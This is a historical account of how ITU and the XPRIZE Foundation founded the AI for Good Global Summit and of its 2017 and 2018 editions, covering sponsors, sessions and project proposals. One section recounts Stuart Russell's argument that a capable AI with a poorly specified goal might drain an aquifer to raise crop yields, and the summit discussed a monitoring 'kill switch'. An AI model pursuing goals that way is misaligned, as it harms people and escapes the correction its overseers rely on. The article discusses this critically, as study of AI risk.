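# The founding and first three years of the AI for Good Global Summit, 2017 to 2019

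## How ITU and the XPRIZE Foundation came to found the summit

The AI for Good Global Summit is an annual conference on using artificial intelligence (AI) for development and humanitarian work. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations (UN) agency in Geneva, held the first one at its headquarters on 7–9 June 2017. It organised the event with the XPRIZE Foundation, a US non-profit that runs prize competitions, and some twenty other UN bodies were partners. At the time, AI mostly meant machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from large sets of examples, and many of the organisers' arguments therefore depended on who had the data.

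ITU was founded in 1865, in the age of the telegraph, and is now the UN's specialised agency for information and communication technologies. Much of its work is technical, which did not make it an obvious host for a debate about AI. It allocates radio spectrum worldwide, according to its self-description in AIwire (2020), and its Standardization Bureau supports the engineers who write common specifications for networks and devices. In the opening session of ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), Houlin Zhao, then Secretary-General, gave the example that smartphones can handle video because of H.264, an ITU standard from more than a decade earlier.

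The organisers made the link through the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals that UN member states set in 2015 to meet by 2030, covering poverty, hunger, health, education and other matters. The goals have 169 targets and 230 indicators, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017), so almost any worthwhile project could fit under them.

Unlike a UN agency, XPRIZE defines a problem, offers a prize of 10, 20 or 30 million dollars and lets anyone try to solve it. "We don't care what your resume is," Marcus Shingles, its chief executive, told the Geneva audience. The IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a smaller contest worth 5 million dollars, led the foundation to ITU. Teams in the contest spent several years applying AI to large social problems. In an article for ITU's website before the 2019 summit, XPRIZE counted 34 teams from 10 countries still competing, with projects such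 as preventing malaria, detecting low birth weight and treating depression. Amir Banifatemi led the competition while managing two venture funds, according to his ITU biography, *Amir Banifatemi*.

### Steps from 2015 to spring 2017

The fullest account of the early steps is *The summit of AI for social good*, which Dave O'Leary, an investor and former college executive, wrote for IT World Canada in the month of the first summit. It centers on Stephen Ibaraki, an investor and technology writer with senior posts in several computing associations.

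According to O'Leary, Ibaraki brought AI into a July 2015 UN review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital technology and development. That October he arranged a briefing on AI and big data for the technology heads of all UN agencies. In May 2016 he met with ITU and argued that AI was important to the SDGs and the world economy. He later decided that ITU and the AI XPRIZE team would suit each other, and introduced them.

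AI then began to feature at ITU's own events. In late 2016, Ibaraki chaired a day of talks on digital finance at the assembly ITU holds every four years on its standards work. The day closed with a session on AI for Good. He returned to the subject at Telecom World, ITU's yearly event for government and industry, and at Kaleidoscope, its academic conference.

Zhao described the events of early 2017 in his welcome address to the summit, but ITU's transcript is a rough live captioning, so details may be off. António Guterres, who had just taken office as UN Secretary-General, telephoned Zhao in early February and, in a call of about forty minutes, asked for briefings on AI. The heads of UN agencies discussed the subject in March and were interested, Zhao recalled, though there were "some concerns with some proposals". Guterres also had in mind a special advisory committee on AI, which would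 start work at the end of March, but suggested waiting until after the summit. If Zhao's account is right, by spring the ITU and XPRIZE project had also become a way for Guterres to find out what the UN should do about AI.

The organisers announced the summit on 23 March. In the press release, ITU (2017) promised "tangible guidance on the tenets of responsible AI development" and described the event as the first of a series of annual conferences. Seven UN partners had signed up by then: the human rights office (OHCHR), UNESCO, UNICEF, the crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), the industrial development organisation (UNIDO), the training institute (UNITAR) and Global Pulse, the UN's big-data unit.

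ITU (2017) had scheduled a ninety-minute briefing on AI for Good at UN headquarters in New York for 20 April, and another in Geneva for 5 May. Zhao's formal invitation to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017) is also dated 20 April, and by then the International Labour Organization (ILO), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) had joined the list. O'Leary wrote that Ibaraki gave the New York keynote and spoke about tracking poverty with neural networks and extending medical care through automated diagnosis.

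### Who founded it

O'Leary called Ibaraki the summit's founder, but he was not a neutral source. The two were founding managing partners of REDDS Venture Investment Partners, and O'Leary sat on a board of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) that Ibaraki co-chaired. The outlet that ran the piece also published Ibaraki's own writing. The tone of the piece makes it less credible too. O'Leary wrote that the summit was "meaningfully impacting 7.2 billion" people, which was nearly everyone alive, and that Ibaraki received an invitation from "the President of the UN", an office that does not exist (he presumably meant the President of the General Assembly).

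Still, ITU's records support the parts of the story they cover. ITU's calendar listed the New York briefing, and Ibaraki moderated the opening session in Geneva. Both the 2017 report and ITU's *Steering Committee* page list him as one of three committee members, with Banifatemi and Reinhard Scholl, deputy director of ITU's Standardization Bureau. O'Leary remains the only known source for the 2015 briefings, the May 2016 meeting and the introduction of XPRIZE to ITU.

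Banifatemi has a rival claim, but his biographies describe his role differently. Leonardo/ISAST's *Amir Banifatemi* says he "initiated the AI for Good movement" and created the summit with ITU. CogX's *Amir Banifatemi* calls him "co-founder and curator", Les Rencontres Économiques' *Amir Banifatemi* calls him only "curator", and the World Economic Forum's *Amir Banifatemi* says he contributed to establishing the summit. Speakers or their assistants usually supply such biographies, so they are weak evidence for anything beyond his close involvement.

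Some accounts credit the two institutions. XPRIZE wrote that it and ITU came together "to co-create and launch" the summit. AI Commons' *AI For Good Global Summit* dates the idea to 2016 and attributes it to a partnership between the two, naming no individual founder. Banifatemi co-founded AI Commons, so the omission of his name is at least not self-serving. The thanks given at the closing session also suggest that the summit had no single founder. In the ITU (2017) transcript, Shingles singled out Scholl, Ibaraki and Banifatemi and thanked "the three of you", while Zhao thanked Banifatemi and Ibaraki by name.

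The evidence supports a joint founding by ITU and the XPRIZE Foundation, with those three men as the organisers. Ibaraki may well have been the go-between, which would explain why he sat on the committee of three despite being an outsider to both organisations. In 2017, only his business partner claimed that he was the sole founder.

### What ITU and XPRIZE wanted

ITU presented itself mainly as a neutral host. In its April invitation, it wrote that debate about AI's place in society had been "the realm of scientists and futurists", and it offered governments, companies, UN agencies and campaigners a "neutral platform" for joining that debate. Zhao wanted ITU to do more than host, saying in March that it "aims to guide AI innovation" towards the SDGs. The summit's web page, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2017*, instead described the agency as "well placed" to do so.

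ITU listed standardisation, along with ethics and policy, among the subjects on which the summit would give guidance. In its report, ITU argued for standards on grounds of fairness, saying that common technical rules may help many players take part in AI.

ITU's most distinctive argument concerned broadband. It wrote in the report that developing countries might have the most to gain from AI and also the most to lose. To benefit, it argued, a country needs vast amounts of data, which exist only where daily life has gone digital on a mass scale. That requires universal, affordable broadband, "which is central to ITU's mission". The reasoning is partly fair, but it is also convenient for ITU because it makes its existing work a condition for benefiting from AI. It also somewhat overstates the need for broadband. One speaker in the same report described a Kenyan service that gives farmers planting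 advice when they call, which requires far less of the user than a broadband line.

Shingles, by contrast, hoped individuals would solve the SDGs. He asked the opening audience who was confident that government or business would do it, and took the lack of raised hands as a sign of wisdom. He expected nearly everyone on earth to be online within seven to ten years, with powerful tools in their pockets, and thought prizes could draw them to work on the goals. Every XPRIZE team would need AI, so the foundation wanted to know the people who built it. He also said that large organisations smother new ideas at their core, and that ITU might serve as the UN's "edge organization", far enough from the centre to experiment. XPRIZE's part in the summit shrank from 2018.

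### Partners, committees and money

By June the number of UN partners had grown from ten to twenty. IP-Watch's *Summit*, an outside news report from Geneva, gave the same number and mentioned UNICEF, WHO and the World Food Programme among them. According to Zhao, Guterres regarded the meeting as a UN event, not an ITU one.

The partners' roles depended partly on when they had joined. Banifatemi chaired the programme committee, whose UN members were ITU and the seven agencies from the March announcement. WHO, ILO and WFP ran sessions but had no seat on the committee. It also included five outside experts: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Peter Norvig of Google, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, the publisher Tim O'Reilly and Lynne Parker of the University of Tennessee. All five worked in North America, which was a narrow choice for a summit so concerned with developing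 countries and left the agencies to represent the rest of the world.

The gold sponsors were the Kay Family Foundation, WikiOmni and Word4App, and the accounting and consulting firm PwC was corporate sponsor. In the programme, ITU credited them with paying for social events and breaks, but its report does not list the amounts. ITU's April invitation had told potential sponsors, both countries and companies, that sponsorship would help them be seen as "an AI leader on the global policy stage". That offer is in some tension with the same letter's reference to a neutral platform.

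Elim Kay, chief executive of the Kay Family Foundation, a summit sponsor, was a deputy chairman of the summit's outreach committee under its chairman, Ibaraki. Kay was also a founding managing partner of REDDS. The outreach chairman, the head of a sponsor and the author of the founding story thus all came from one investment firm. ITU printed Kay's and Ibaraki's affiliations in its report, and there is no evidence that the money bought influence over the programme, which another committee handled. The foundation was again a gold sponsor of the planned 2020 summit, as AIwire's notice shows.

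Other companies were also closely involved. Neil Sahota, who worked in business development for IBM Watson, was another deputy chairman for outreach, and XPRIZE's AI contest carried IBM's brand. Rupert Stadler, chief executive of the carmaker Audi, gave the first keynote. He had started a think tank on AI and society, and Ibaraki was a member.

### The programme as designed

The organisers planned three days with 12 plenary sessions and 16 "breakthrough groups", parallel discussions that were each to report proposals to the full meeting. The programme of ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017) gives the first day to three long plenaries, on the state of AI, coming changes and a roadmap for collaboration. The second and third days cover four clusters of themes. For each cluster, a plenary introduces the themes, four groups meet in separate rooms for 90 minutes, and their rapporteurs present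 the results in another plenary. The programme ends with a closing plenary.

| Cluster | Breakthrough group | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, ethics and societal challenges | Privacy and security | UNICRI, OHCHR, Global Pulse |
| | Ethical development of AI | Global Pulse, UNESCO, OHCHR |
| | Future of work | ILO, UNIDO, UN economic and social affairs department (UNDESA) |
| | Humans and machines | Marie-Hélène Parizeau (UNESCO ethics commission), Joseph Konstan (University of Minnesota) |
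| Common good and sustainable living | AI for prosperity | Yoshua Bengio |
| | Social good data | Global Pulse, UNDESA |
| | Healthier citizens | WHO |
| | Smart cities and communities | ITU, UNIDO |
| Poverty reduction and capacity building | Ending hunger | WFP, International Fund for Agricultural Development |
| | Disaster prevention and relief | UNICEF |
| | Education | UNESCO, UNITAR, WIPO, UNICRI |
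| | Equality in access to AI | OHCHR, UNIDO, ITU, Amnesty International |
| Investment and designing the future | Investing for impact | Ash Fontana (Zetta Ventures) |
| | Measures of success | XPRIZE |
| | Approaches by governments, industry and others | Lynne Parker |
| | Roadmap for collaboration | XPRIZE, ITU |

UN agencies mostly led the groups that matched their mandates. An investor and XPRIZE led the groups on money and measurement. In the last cluster, the only UN agency in a lead role was ITU, which co-led the roadmap group.

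Four groups shared each thirty-minute reporting session, which gave each about seven minutes. ITU wanted every group to come back with "near-term, practical applications of AI". That request suited people discussing crop yields better than it suited the privacy group, whose brief was to ask whether existing safeguards could survive the technology. The prosperity group was to consider how the gains from automation might reach people who do not own the machines, which is at least as much a question about taxes and ownership as about software. ITU was still revising the briefs as delegates arrived, and the investment group's brief is dated 7 June, the day the summit opened.

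## The first summit, June 2017: promises, warnings and proposals

More than 500 people attended the summit, according to ITU's report. In the closing session, Zhao put attendance at more than 470, including speakers, according to the transcript, ITU's *Applying AI for Good* (2017). ITU also reported that press coverage had reached over 100 million people and was "overwhelmingly positive", but did not explain how it measured reach or tone. IP-Watch headlined its account of the first day with a call to build safeguards now.

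In the report's foreword, Zhao and Shingles called the summit the first event to launch an "inclusive global dialogue" on how AI might benefit humanity. The claim to be first depends largely on the word "inclusive", because large technology companies had already started the Partnership on AI for a similar purpose. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described the partnership, which UNICEF and Human Rights Watch were joining, on the last day of the summit.

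### The case for benefit

Some of the most precise claims were about medicine. Lynne Parker gave error rates for pathology, the study of tissue for signs of disease: 3.5 per cent for the best doctors, 7.5 per cent for the best AI and 0.5 per cent for the two together. Adding the AI cut the doctors' error rate by six-sevenths even though the AI was less accurate than they were, which can happen if the two make mistakes on different cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on the same case only about 0.26 per cent of the time, so 0.5 per cent is plausible, provided that someone can settle the cases where they disagree. ITU's report does not cite a study for these figures.

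Speakers on hunger placed their main hope in satellite images. Robert Opp of the World Food Programme (WFP) said that 800 million people lacked enough food. His colleague Sarah Muir showed how WFP planned to search very detailed images for at-risk places that were hard to reach. Andrew Zolli of Planet Labs, which operates miniature satellites, said his company was already monitoring planting in Kenya, a flood in Sri Lanka and a camp for displaced people in Uganda.

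Lars Bromley, an analyst at UNOSAT, the UN's satellite imagery service, said that eight hours of automated classification produced about 80 per cent of the answer, and that a person still had to clean up the result. Nine times out of ten, he said, the problem went to a human analyst instead.

Moustapha Cissé, a researcher at Facebook, thought the field was also choosing the wrong problems. Americans were debating self-driving trucks, which might replace 3.5 million drivers, nearly all of them men. Detecting whitefly, a pest that attacks cassava, could improve the lives of about 30 million Ugandans.

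### How much of the solution was AI?

Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook together, used the closing session to lower expectations. Norvig repeated a colleague's comparison of AI to the raisins in raisin bread, which is mostly bread.

Norvig described a project on blindness in Africa that sent nurses to villages and referred some patients to a city hospital. The walk could take three to five days, and people who doubted they would get an operation did not go. The project then handed out certificates promising the operation. The hospital would have treated patients without one, but the certificates built trust, which he thought mattered more than the technology linking village and hospital.

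Russell had worked with the organisation in Vienna that monitors the planet for secret nuclear tests. The work there suited AI unusually well, because the organisation already had a global network of sensors and a clear question to answer. Even so, negotiating a contract that involved no money took them two years. Work on hunger has no such clear question to start from, and Russell was not sure that AI was a large part of the solution. He warned UN agencies against thinking that they need only collect data and let deep learning, the method behind most recent AI successes, "do something magic".

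He expected the greatest benefit from cheap one-to-one teaching. He said AI tutors had failed for forty years because they could not converse with pupils and had no knowledge of the subject they taught. He thought both problems could be solved in the medium term.

### Warnings from UN agencies and campaigners

Guterres, speaking by video, said that developing countries could gain from AI but faced the highest risk of being left behind. Other speakers suggested how that might happen. Olga Memedovic of UNIDO expected some production to return to rich countries and poor ones to lose low-skilled manufacturing jobs. Peter Lee of Microsoft pointed out that machine learning looks automatic but needs highly trained, expensive people.

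Margaret Chan, then finishing her second term as head of WHO, gave the most detailed warning about a single field, health care. According to ITU's transcript, she said most health facilities in many countries she had visited lacked basics such as electricity and running water. She asked what good an early diagnosis of skin or breast cancer does in a country that cannot offer treatment. Her question applies to Parker's figures, since a lower error rate helps only patients who can get treatment.

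Chan's other concern was liability. Regulators license doctors and control medicines, but if a smartphone app misses a symptom of a serious disease, it is unclear whom the patient can sue. She wanted regulators to settle such questions before products reached the market. Still, developing countries expected to be short of 18 million health workers, and she thought machines might relieve some of the burden on overloaded staff.

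According to ITU's report, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, said that weapon systems able to select and attack targets independently were already in place. IP-Watch reported only that she saw no technical barrier to developing them. She also said that no multilateral rules covered military AI, and that distance between a weapon's user and its target lowers the threshold for violence. Russell had already called for a ban. According to Synced, an AI news site, he meant weapons such as armed quadcopters that could hunt enemy fighters through a city, but not drones for which a person makes every targeting decision.

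Cindy Smith, director of UNICRI, said of crime, "If you build it, criminals will use it." Russell said that thefts from bank accounts already exceeded 100 billion dollars a year, and that AI could make the problem much worse.

Salil Shetty, the head of Amnesty International, asked who AI would be good for. In his speech, published in ITU's *Transformations on the Horizon* (2017), he said that eight people owned as much as the poorer half of humanity, and that power over personal data was similarly concentrated in a few companies and governments. He feared that AI systems would control access to health care. Frederike Kaltheuner of Privacy International cited a US study in which 91 per cent of people agreed that they had lost control of their data.

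Shetty wanted AI ethics to rest on human rights, and announced an Amnesty programme on the subject. His reasons were partly moral and partly practical, since governments already have binding human rights obligations and campaigners would not have to start from scratch.

### Russell's King Midas argument

Russell worried most that a very capable machine with the wrong purpose could do great harm by doing its job well, even with no criminal, army or greedy company involved. He expected AI to make better decisions than humans across a wide range of activities (IP-Watch, 2017), which would make it extremely good at carrying out whatever purpose people gave it. But people have a long history of specifying their purposes badly, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and then could no longer eat.

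This problem gets worse as systems become more capable. If someone tells a system to raise crop yields without mentioning groundwater, a weak system might raise yields slightly, but a powerful one might drain the aquifer because nothing in its instructions tells it not to. Russell called for "human-compatible AI" in response, though ITU's summary does not explain how engineers would build it.

On the last day, Russell said he had dwelt on risks because he was sure everyone else would talk about opportunities, and that he had been right. This was a little unfair to Chan, Nakamitsu and Shetty, who had all given warnings on the first day, before his talk. It was a fairer description of his fellow AI researchers, several of whom had stressed the technology's current limits more than its risks.

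### How close was human-level AI?

The urgency of Russell's argument depends partly on how soon such machines arrive, and the speakers disagreed sharply about that. Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientific director of the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA, had no doubt that AI would match humans within a few decades and then surpass them. He argued that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, and so a million times cheaper in thirty. He also argued that the step from monkey-level to human-level AI should be short, because evolution took about 3.5 billion years to produce a monkey but only some tens of millions more to produce a human. He also predicted that AI would spread across the galaxy.

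Yoshua Bengio, one of the main developers of deep learning, thought human-level AI was "very, very far" away. He said almost all the recent breakthroughs depended on supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for millions of examples. But according to Synced, he also said existing methods would yield about twenty years of gains even if research stopped immediately.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had founded an AI company, was more sceptical still. He thought AI could handle tasks that take a person less than a second of thought, if enough labelled data existed. He showed a picture that a captioning program had described as a refrigerator full of food and drinks, an error no healthy person would make. He also argued that AI could not learn common sense from examples alone. Nobody, for instance, would want a robot with a chainsaw to need 50,000 attempts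 to learn not to cut off the branch it is sitting on.

The main question was whether cheaper computing would be enough or important ideas were still missing. Schmidhuber's trend was about hardware, and his comparison with evolution assumed that engineers would find the steps in the same order as nature. Marcus and Bengio had better evidence about the systems of 2017, but the failures of those systems are weak evidence about how long the next generation will take.

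In 2023 Bengio said that human-level AI could be much closer than he had believed. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, also shortened his estimate of when it would arrive that year.

Schmidhuber had an answer to the problem of control. He said that nobody can prove children will always behave well, but parents educate them, and his laboratory likewise punished robots for doing wrong and rewarded them for doing right. This is a weak reply to Russell, because a reward is itself a way of stating a purpose, and whoever sets it can make the same mistake as Midas.

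### Proposals for rules, money and shared knowledge

The privacy group recommended model laws on privacy and security, which countries could adopt independently. This was among the more realistic proposals because it needed no treaty. However, the governments, companies and campaigners drafting the laws would first have to agree on them, and countries could still decline to adopt them.

Robert Kirkpatrick, director of Global Pulse, said that data had fallen into the hands of an "extractive industry" that was opaque and unregulated. He foresaw a more ambitious response, with international "soft law" and potentially a Convention on AI. Unlike soft law, a convention normally binds the states that join it. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington doubted that any fixed set of rules could work, because AI changes so fast that the rules would soon permit the wrong things or forbid the right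 ones. His objection applies more to a detailed treaty than to one that sets broad principles.

Kirkpatrick also suggested a Global Fund for AI for Social Good, which would pay for research and distribute proven tools as open-source software. The investment group proposed a cheaper fund that would look for existing AI systems that developing countries could easily adapt. Adaptation might well have cost more than the group supposed, given Norvig's story about the certificates.

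The "kill switch" proposal came from the group on ethics. Its rapporteur, Andy Chen of the IEEE Computer Society, an engineers' association, proposed monitoring what an AI system does, judging how risky that activity is, and setting a threshold at which someone would shut the system down. ITU's summary does not specify who would set the threshold or shut the system down. The group formally recommended a milder measure, ethical guidelines that give priority to AI's effects on developing countries.

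The tax proposals made less progress. Participants raised the idea of taxing data collection, and Wendell Wallach of Yale raised the idea of taxing AI to offset its effects on jobs. The prosperity group reached no clear direction on the AI tax.

Parker's group on government and industry approaches asked for a repository of AI for Good projects, partnerships and good practice. Norvig independently wanted one, so that people would not have to solve the same problem repeatedly. The session's moderator, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of ITU, noted that others had suggested it during the week. The idea was inexpensive and uncontroversial, and it suited ITU, whose strength was bringing people together.

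### The dispute over a "CERN for AI"

Marcus made the boldest proposal, which was to create an institution for AI similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN brings together thousands of researchers to do work that no single laboratory could manage.

He had three premises. World-changing AI would almost certainly require "massive, interdisciplinary collaboration", in the words of ITU's *Reality check*. Ideally it would be a public good, but a few corporations were on course to own it. Existing arrangements would not produce it, because companies focused on commercialising the latest techniques and university laboratories were too small and too isolated from one another.

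In the closing session, Russell questioned the comparison with CERN. Physicists built CERN, he said, because they needed a 65-billion-dollar machine that no university could afford, and AI needed no such machine. He said AI did need an organisation to roll out and maintain useful systems, since many successful applications "evaporate" when nobody looks after them.

Marcus replied from the floor. (The transcript labels him only as an audience member, but he refers to his own talk.) He said the machine had cost about 7.5 billion dollars, but that his point was not its price. He cared about public ownership, and about problems such as common sense and natural language, on which he thought the field had made no real progress. Russell agreed that major advances should remain in the public domain but was not convinced that a huge new institution was the way to keep them there. He also rejected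 the claim of no progress, pointing out that formal logic, which he considered one component of general AI, was 2,500 years old. Bogdan-Martin then cut him off because some delegates had flights to catch.

Marcus and Russell were partly addressing different problems. Marcus wanted an institution to invent better AI, and Russell wanted one to keep existing AI working in the field. Russell's proposal fitted the summit's purpose better, since a village clinic needs maintenance more than a theory of common sense. But his point about equipment no longer holds for the largest AI models, which require data centres that cost billions of dollars. By his own reasoning, a CERN makes sense in that situation. The roadmap group included a "CERN for AI" among its suggestions but did not settle what it would do.

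### What the organisers promised, and what followed

According to ITU's programme, the closing session would draw on all the groups' proposals to develop strategies, including a roadmap for ethical, safe and democratic access to AI. The session consisted of three talks, some questions and closing remarks, and did not produce these strategies. ITU's later summary of the sixteen groups listed their suggestions without budgets or deadlines.

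Shingles made a more specific proposal, to bring the summit's participants together between January and March 2018 to add AI to XPRIZE's work on housing. XPRIZE was already using 2.5 million dollars from the retailer Lowe's to study how to make housing healthy, safe and affordable over the next ten to twenty years, and Shingles hoped the effort would lead to global competitions. He also mentioned a possible prize for machine reading, an idea from breakfast with Marcus that morning. XPRIZE does not appear to have launched a competition on either subject.

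Zhao promised to brief Guterres, devote the first special issue of ITU's new journal to AI, and make AI the theme of the agency's annual awareness day in 2018. He also invited everyone back that year, when project tracks would replace the breakthrough groups.

The summit's clearest technical follow-up was in ITU's own field. IP-Watch (2017) reported that Chaesub Lee, director of ITU's Standardization Bureau, had compared AI to an engine and data to its oil, and complained that there was no standard way to manage the data. Thomas Wiegand of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, a German research centre, had suggested that machine learning in communications was ready for standards. In November 2017 ITU set up a focus group, a temporary body open to non-members, to study machine learning for future networks, including 5G mobile networks. The group closely matched Wiegand's suggestion, but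 it studied how to run networks better, which had little to do with hunger or disease.

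## The second summit, May 2018: four tracks and 35 project proposals

The first summit left ITU with many suggestions and almost nobody responsible for carrying them out. When the second opened in Geneva on 15 May 2018, Reinhard Scholl told the audience that it should be "more than a conference". According to the transcript, ITU's *Goal of the Summit* (2018), he hoped people had come with projects that were 20, 40 or 60 per cent ready and would improve them over the three days. Ideally, someone would then take responsibility for a project and come back in 2019 to report what had and had not worked.

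Amir Banifatemi, who opened the summit with him, said that the 2017 meeting had covered many topics, but that people had to define a problem clearly before they could act on it by finding a solution and someone to fund it. The organisers therefore replaced the 16 breakthrough groups with four tracks, on satellite imagery, health, smart cities and trust in AI.

### How the tracks worked

Volunteer teams spent about two months before the summit looking for projects. On the first day, speakers discussed the SDGs and showed what UN agencies were already doing with AI, and in the evening each team pitched its track. The tracks ran in parallel all through the second day, so delegates had to choose between them. On the third morning, the track leaders had about ten minutes each to report to the full meeting, while the audience sent in suggestions through a web app. The moderator, Kenny Chen, had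 planned about 25 minutes of discussion afterwards, but ITU's *Ideas for Impact* (2018) shows that only ten minutes remained. Most of the useful criticism must have come on the second day, from people who had chosen to attend that track.

ITU had published its criteria for proposals in February, in *2nd ‘AI for Good Global Summit’ takes action to ensure AI benefits* (2018). Mentors from government, industry, universities and civil society would judge whether each proposal was feasible, could grow, addressed a truly global problem and met a need that neither markets nor governments were meeting, and how much support it had.

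Banifatemi wrote in Communications of the ACM that XPRIZE's incentive model had inspired the design. The summit offered no prize, however, and the teams found many of the projects through their own contacts. The organisers mainly borrowed the idea of pitching projects to people who might reject them. ITU's announcement of the results, *Global summit generates 35 pioneering proposals using power of artificial intelligence* (2018), listed the proposals without scores or a ranking.

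### New partners

XPRIZE's formal role shrank, although its model spread. ITU now listed itself as organiser and XPRIZE, its co-organiser in 2017, as a partner, along with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing. Banifatemi and Stephen Ibaraki stayed on the organising committees, but ITU now listed Ibaraki under ACM. The gold sponsors included ACM, the Kay Family Foundation, PwC and Saudi Arabia.

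ITU named 11 UN partners in February and counted 32 by May. Attendance figures for the summit differ. In ITU's *Closing* (2018), Houlin Zhao thanked more than 800 participants from more than 60 countries, while Banifatemi wrote of "500+ attendees". ITU's planning slides list 499 people from 93 countries for 2017, so the second summit may have drawn more people from fewer countries. Zhao admitted that few had come from Africa. He had promoted the summit at a meeting there only the week before, too late for most people to make the trip.

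### Where the 35 proposals came from

| Track | Leaders | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite imagery | Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) | 4 |
| Health | Marcel Salathé (EPFL, Lausanne), Ramesh Krishnamurthy and Sameer Pujari (WHO) | 15 |
| Smart cities | Renato de Castro (smart-city consultant), Alexandre Cadain (Anima) | 7 |
| Trust in AI | Huw Price and Stephen Cave (Cambridge), Francesca Rossi (IBM and University of Padova) | 9 |

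Few of the 35 proposals were conceived at the summit, although ITU wrote that expert teams had "conceived" them there. Scholl had asked for half-finished projects, and Price said his team had developed its nine over two or three months. A participant who worked on trust and technology at Cambridge wrote in *Rough notes from the AI for Global Good Summit* (2018) that most of the projects had been proposed, or were already under way, before the summit. An existing team is more likely to finish a project, so this is not a criticism of the projects, but it makes their number a poor measure of what the summit itself achieved.

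### Forests, cattle and crop insurance

Russell said he led the satellite track in name only and that specialists had done the work. In ITU's *Breakthrough Pitches* (2018), he estimated that satellites photographed the whole earth every day in enough detail to show objects 50 centimetres across. That would come to about two billion one-megapixel photographs a day, far more than people could look at, and he wanted AI to turn them into a database that anyone could query. His estimate was high, because although Planet Labs did photograph nearly all land daily, each of its pixels covered three to five metres, and sharper pictures existed only for selected places.

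The software was also not yet accurate enough. Russell said that the UN had counted the dwellings in a Jordanian refugee camp by hand, and that one project to find houses automatically was only about 50 per cent accurate. In another session, ITU's *Safe and Secure AI* (2018), Robert Kirkpatrick of Global Pulse reported about 95 per cent accuracy for a tool that marks structures in camps, but said the UN's satellite analysts had told him they needed 97.5 per cent.

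The first of the track's four proposals was to predict deforestation. Developers would go back through a year of weekly or daily images of a place where loggers had cleared the forest, and train a program to recognise what came before the clearing. A new road is one clue, because loggers need it to bring in machines and take out trees. But many roads have innocent purposes, so the program would also need information such as permits and nearby settlements. With an early warning, police could act before the loggers had made their money.

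The cattle proposal was for places such as South Sudan, where raids on herds lead to wider violence. An owner whose cows had vanished overnight could look up where they were and who had taken them. Finding cows in a sharp satellite image is fairly easy, but at 50 centimetres per pixel a cow is only about four pixels long, so it is hard to tell one from another. Russell compared the task to tracking a missile on radar. The radar detects the missile every 1.2 seconds, while the satellite might photograph the cow every 1.2 days, but in both cases the software has to match each dot with one in the previous picture. A cow can walk only so far in a day, which rules out many matches, and the few animals with GPS trackers would supply training examples. Tracking whole herds seems much more realistic than tracking one cow within a herd.

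Micro-insurance suited the summit's criteria best because the market failure was clear. Visiting a small farm to assess a claim costs an insurer more than the farmer can pay in premiums. If satellite images could show crop yields and flooding, the insurer would not need to visit. But such a business already existed. Wendell Wallach of Yale told a first-day plenary about Pula, which insured 611,000 small farmers in Africa through policies packed into bags of seed and fertiliser (ITU). Pula estimated rainfall from satellite data and, if the rains failed, sent farmers a message entitling them to another bag.

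Russell called the last proposal "project 0" because the others depended on it. He said the world arguably had too many pilot projects, few of which ever became permanent services. A weather forecast is available to anyone with a phone because someone maintains the satellites, storage, computers and distribution behind it. Global Forest Watch, which monitors forests, had paid a great deal to build such a system for a single purpose. Russell wanted one shared platform to which people could add new kinds of analysis. The proposal developed his 2017 argument that useful AI systems disappear when nobody maintains them. It was probably the track's best idea, but also the one that most needed a large, permanent budget.

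A fifth idea came from the floor on the last morning, when David Jensen of UN Environment proposed a dashboard for monitoring the world's fresh water. Russell welcomed it as an example of why project 0 was necessary. UN Environment and its partners later built such a service, the Freshwater Ecosystems Explorer, which opened in 2020. The summit deserves little credit for it, because Digital Watch's *Ideas for impact* (2018), an outside report on the session, describes the dashboard as a partnership that UN Environment already had with Google, NASA, the European Union and the European Space Agency. Unlike most of the 35 proposals, the dashboard had an agency that needed the result and partners that already held the data.

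### Cities that learn from failure

The smart cities track came closest to creating something new at the summit itself. Representatives of a Brazilian city described its work with women in shelters, and a South African developer had a chatbot that people could talk to about abusive relationships. The track's leaders combined the two into a proposal against gender violence. Another proposal was for a virtual model of a city, where officials could test decisions before imposing them on residents.

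According to Cadain, Amsterdam contributed a "graveyard" of failed ideas for others to study, and said that about 70 per cent of what it had tried in recent years had not worked. The track proposed to extend this into an "Internet of Cities" through which local governments would share data and experience. The proposal left open what would persuade cities to publish their own mistakes, which they have much less reason to do than to read about those of other cities.

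### Health and the problem of testing

The 15 health proposals were at different stages. Some teams had working software, including one that tracked health trends on social media, while a plan to expand AI in India's public health system was still a concept. One proposal would help health workers identify the snake after a bite. Another, with UNICEF, would detect malnutrition from photographs of children's faces.

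Salathé had warned on the first day that a skin-cancer program trained mostly on white skin might fail on other patients. A program that analyzes children's faces could fail in the same way. He also asked what a doctor should do with an accurate diagnosis from a program that cannot explain it. These problems affected nearly all the proposals, and 15 teams tackling them separately would have wasted effort.

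Thomas Wiegand of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute suggested that ITU set up a focus group, like the one already studying machine learning for 5G networks. Members would describe uses of AI in health, agree on data formats and decide how to check that the software worked, with "some degree of certification" as a goal. WHO supported the idea at once. Wiegand hoped to have results by the next summit, though the group would have to fund itself and did not yet have a sponsor.

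ITU established the Focus Group on AI for Health in July 2018, with WHO as its partner and Wiegand as chairman. The group planned mainly to benchmark medical AI by giving competing programs the same test and comparing their scores. For each medical problem, a topic group of doctors and engineers would define the task, collect cases with known answers and decide how to score mistakes. Developers would then submit their software, and the focus group would run it on cases the developers had never seen. The test cases must stay secret because developers who know them can tune a program to them, even without meaning to, and it will then do worse on real patients.

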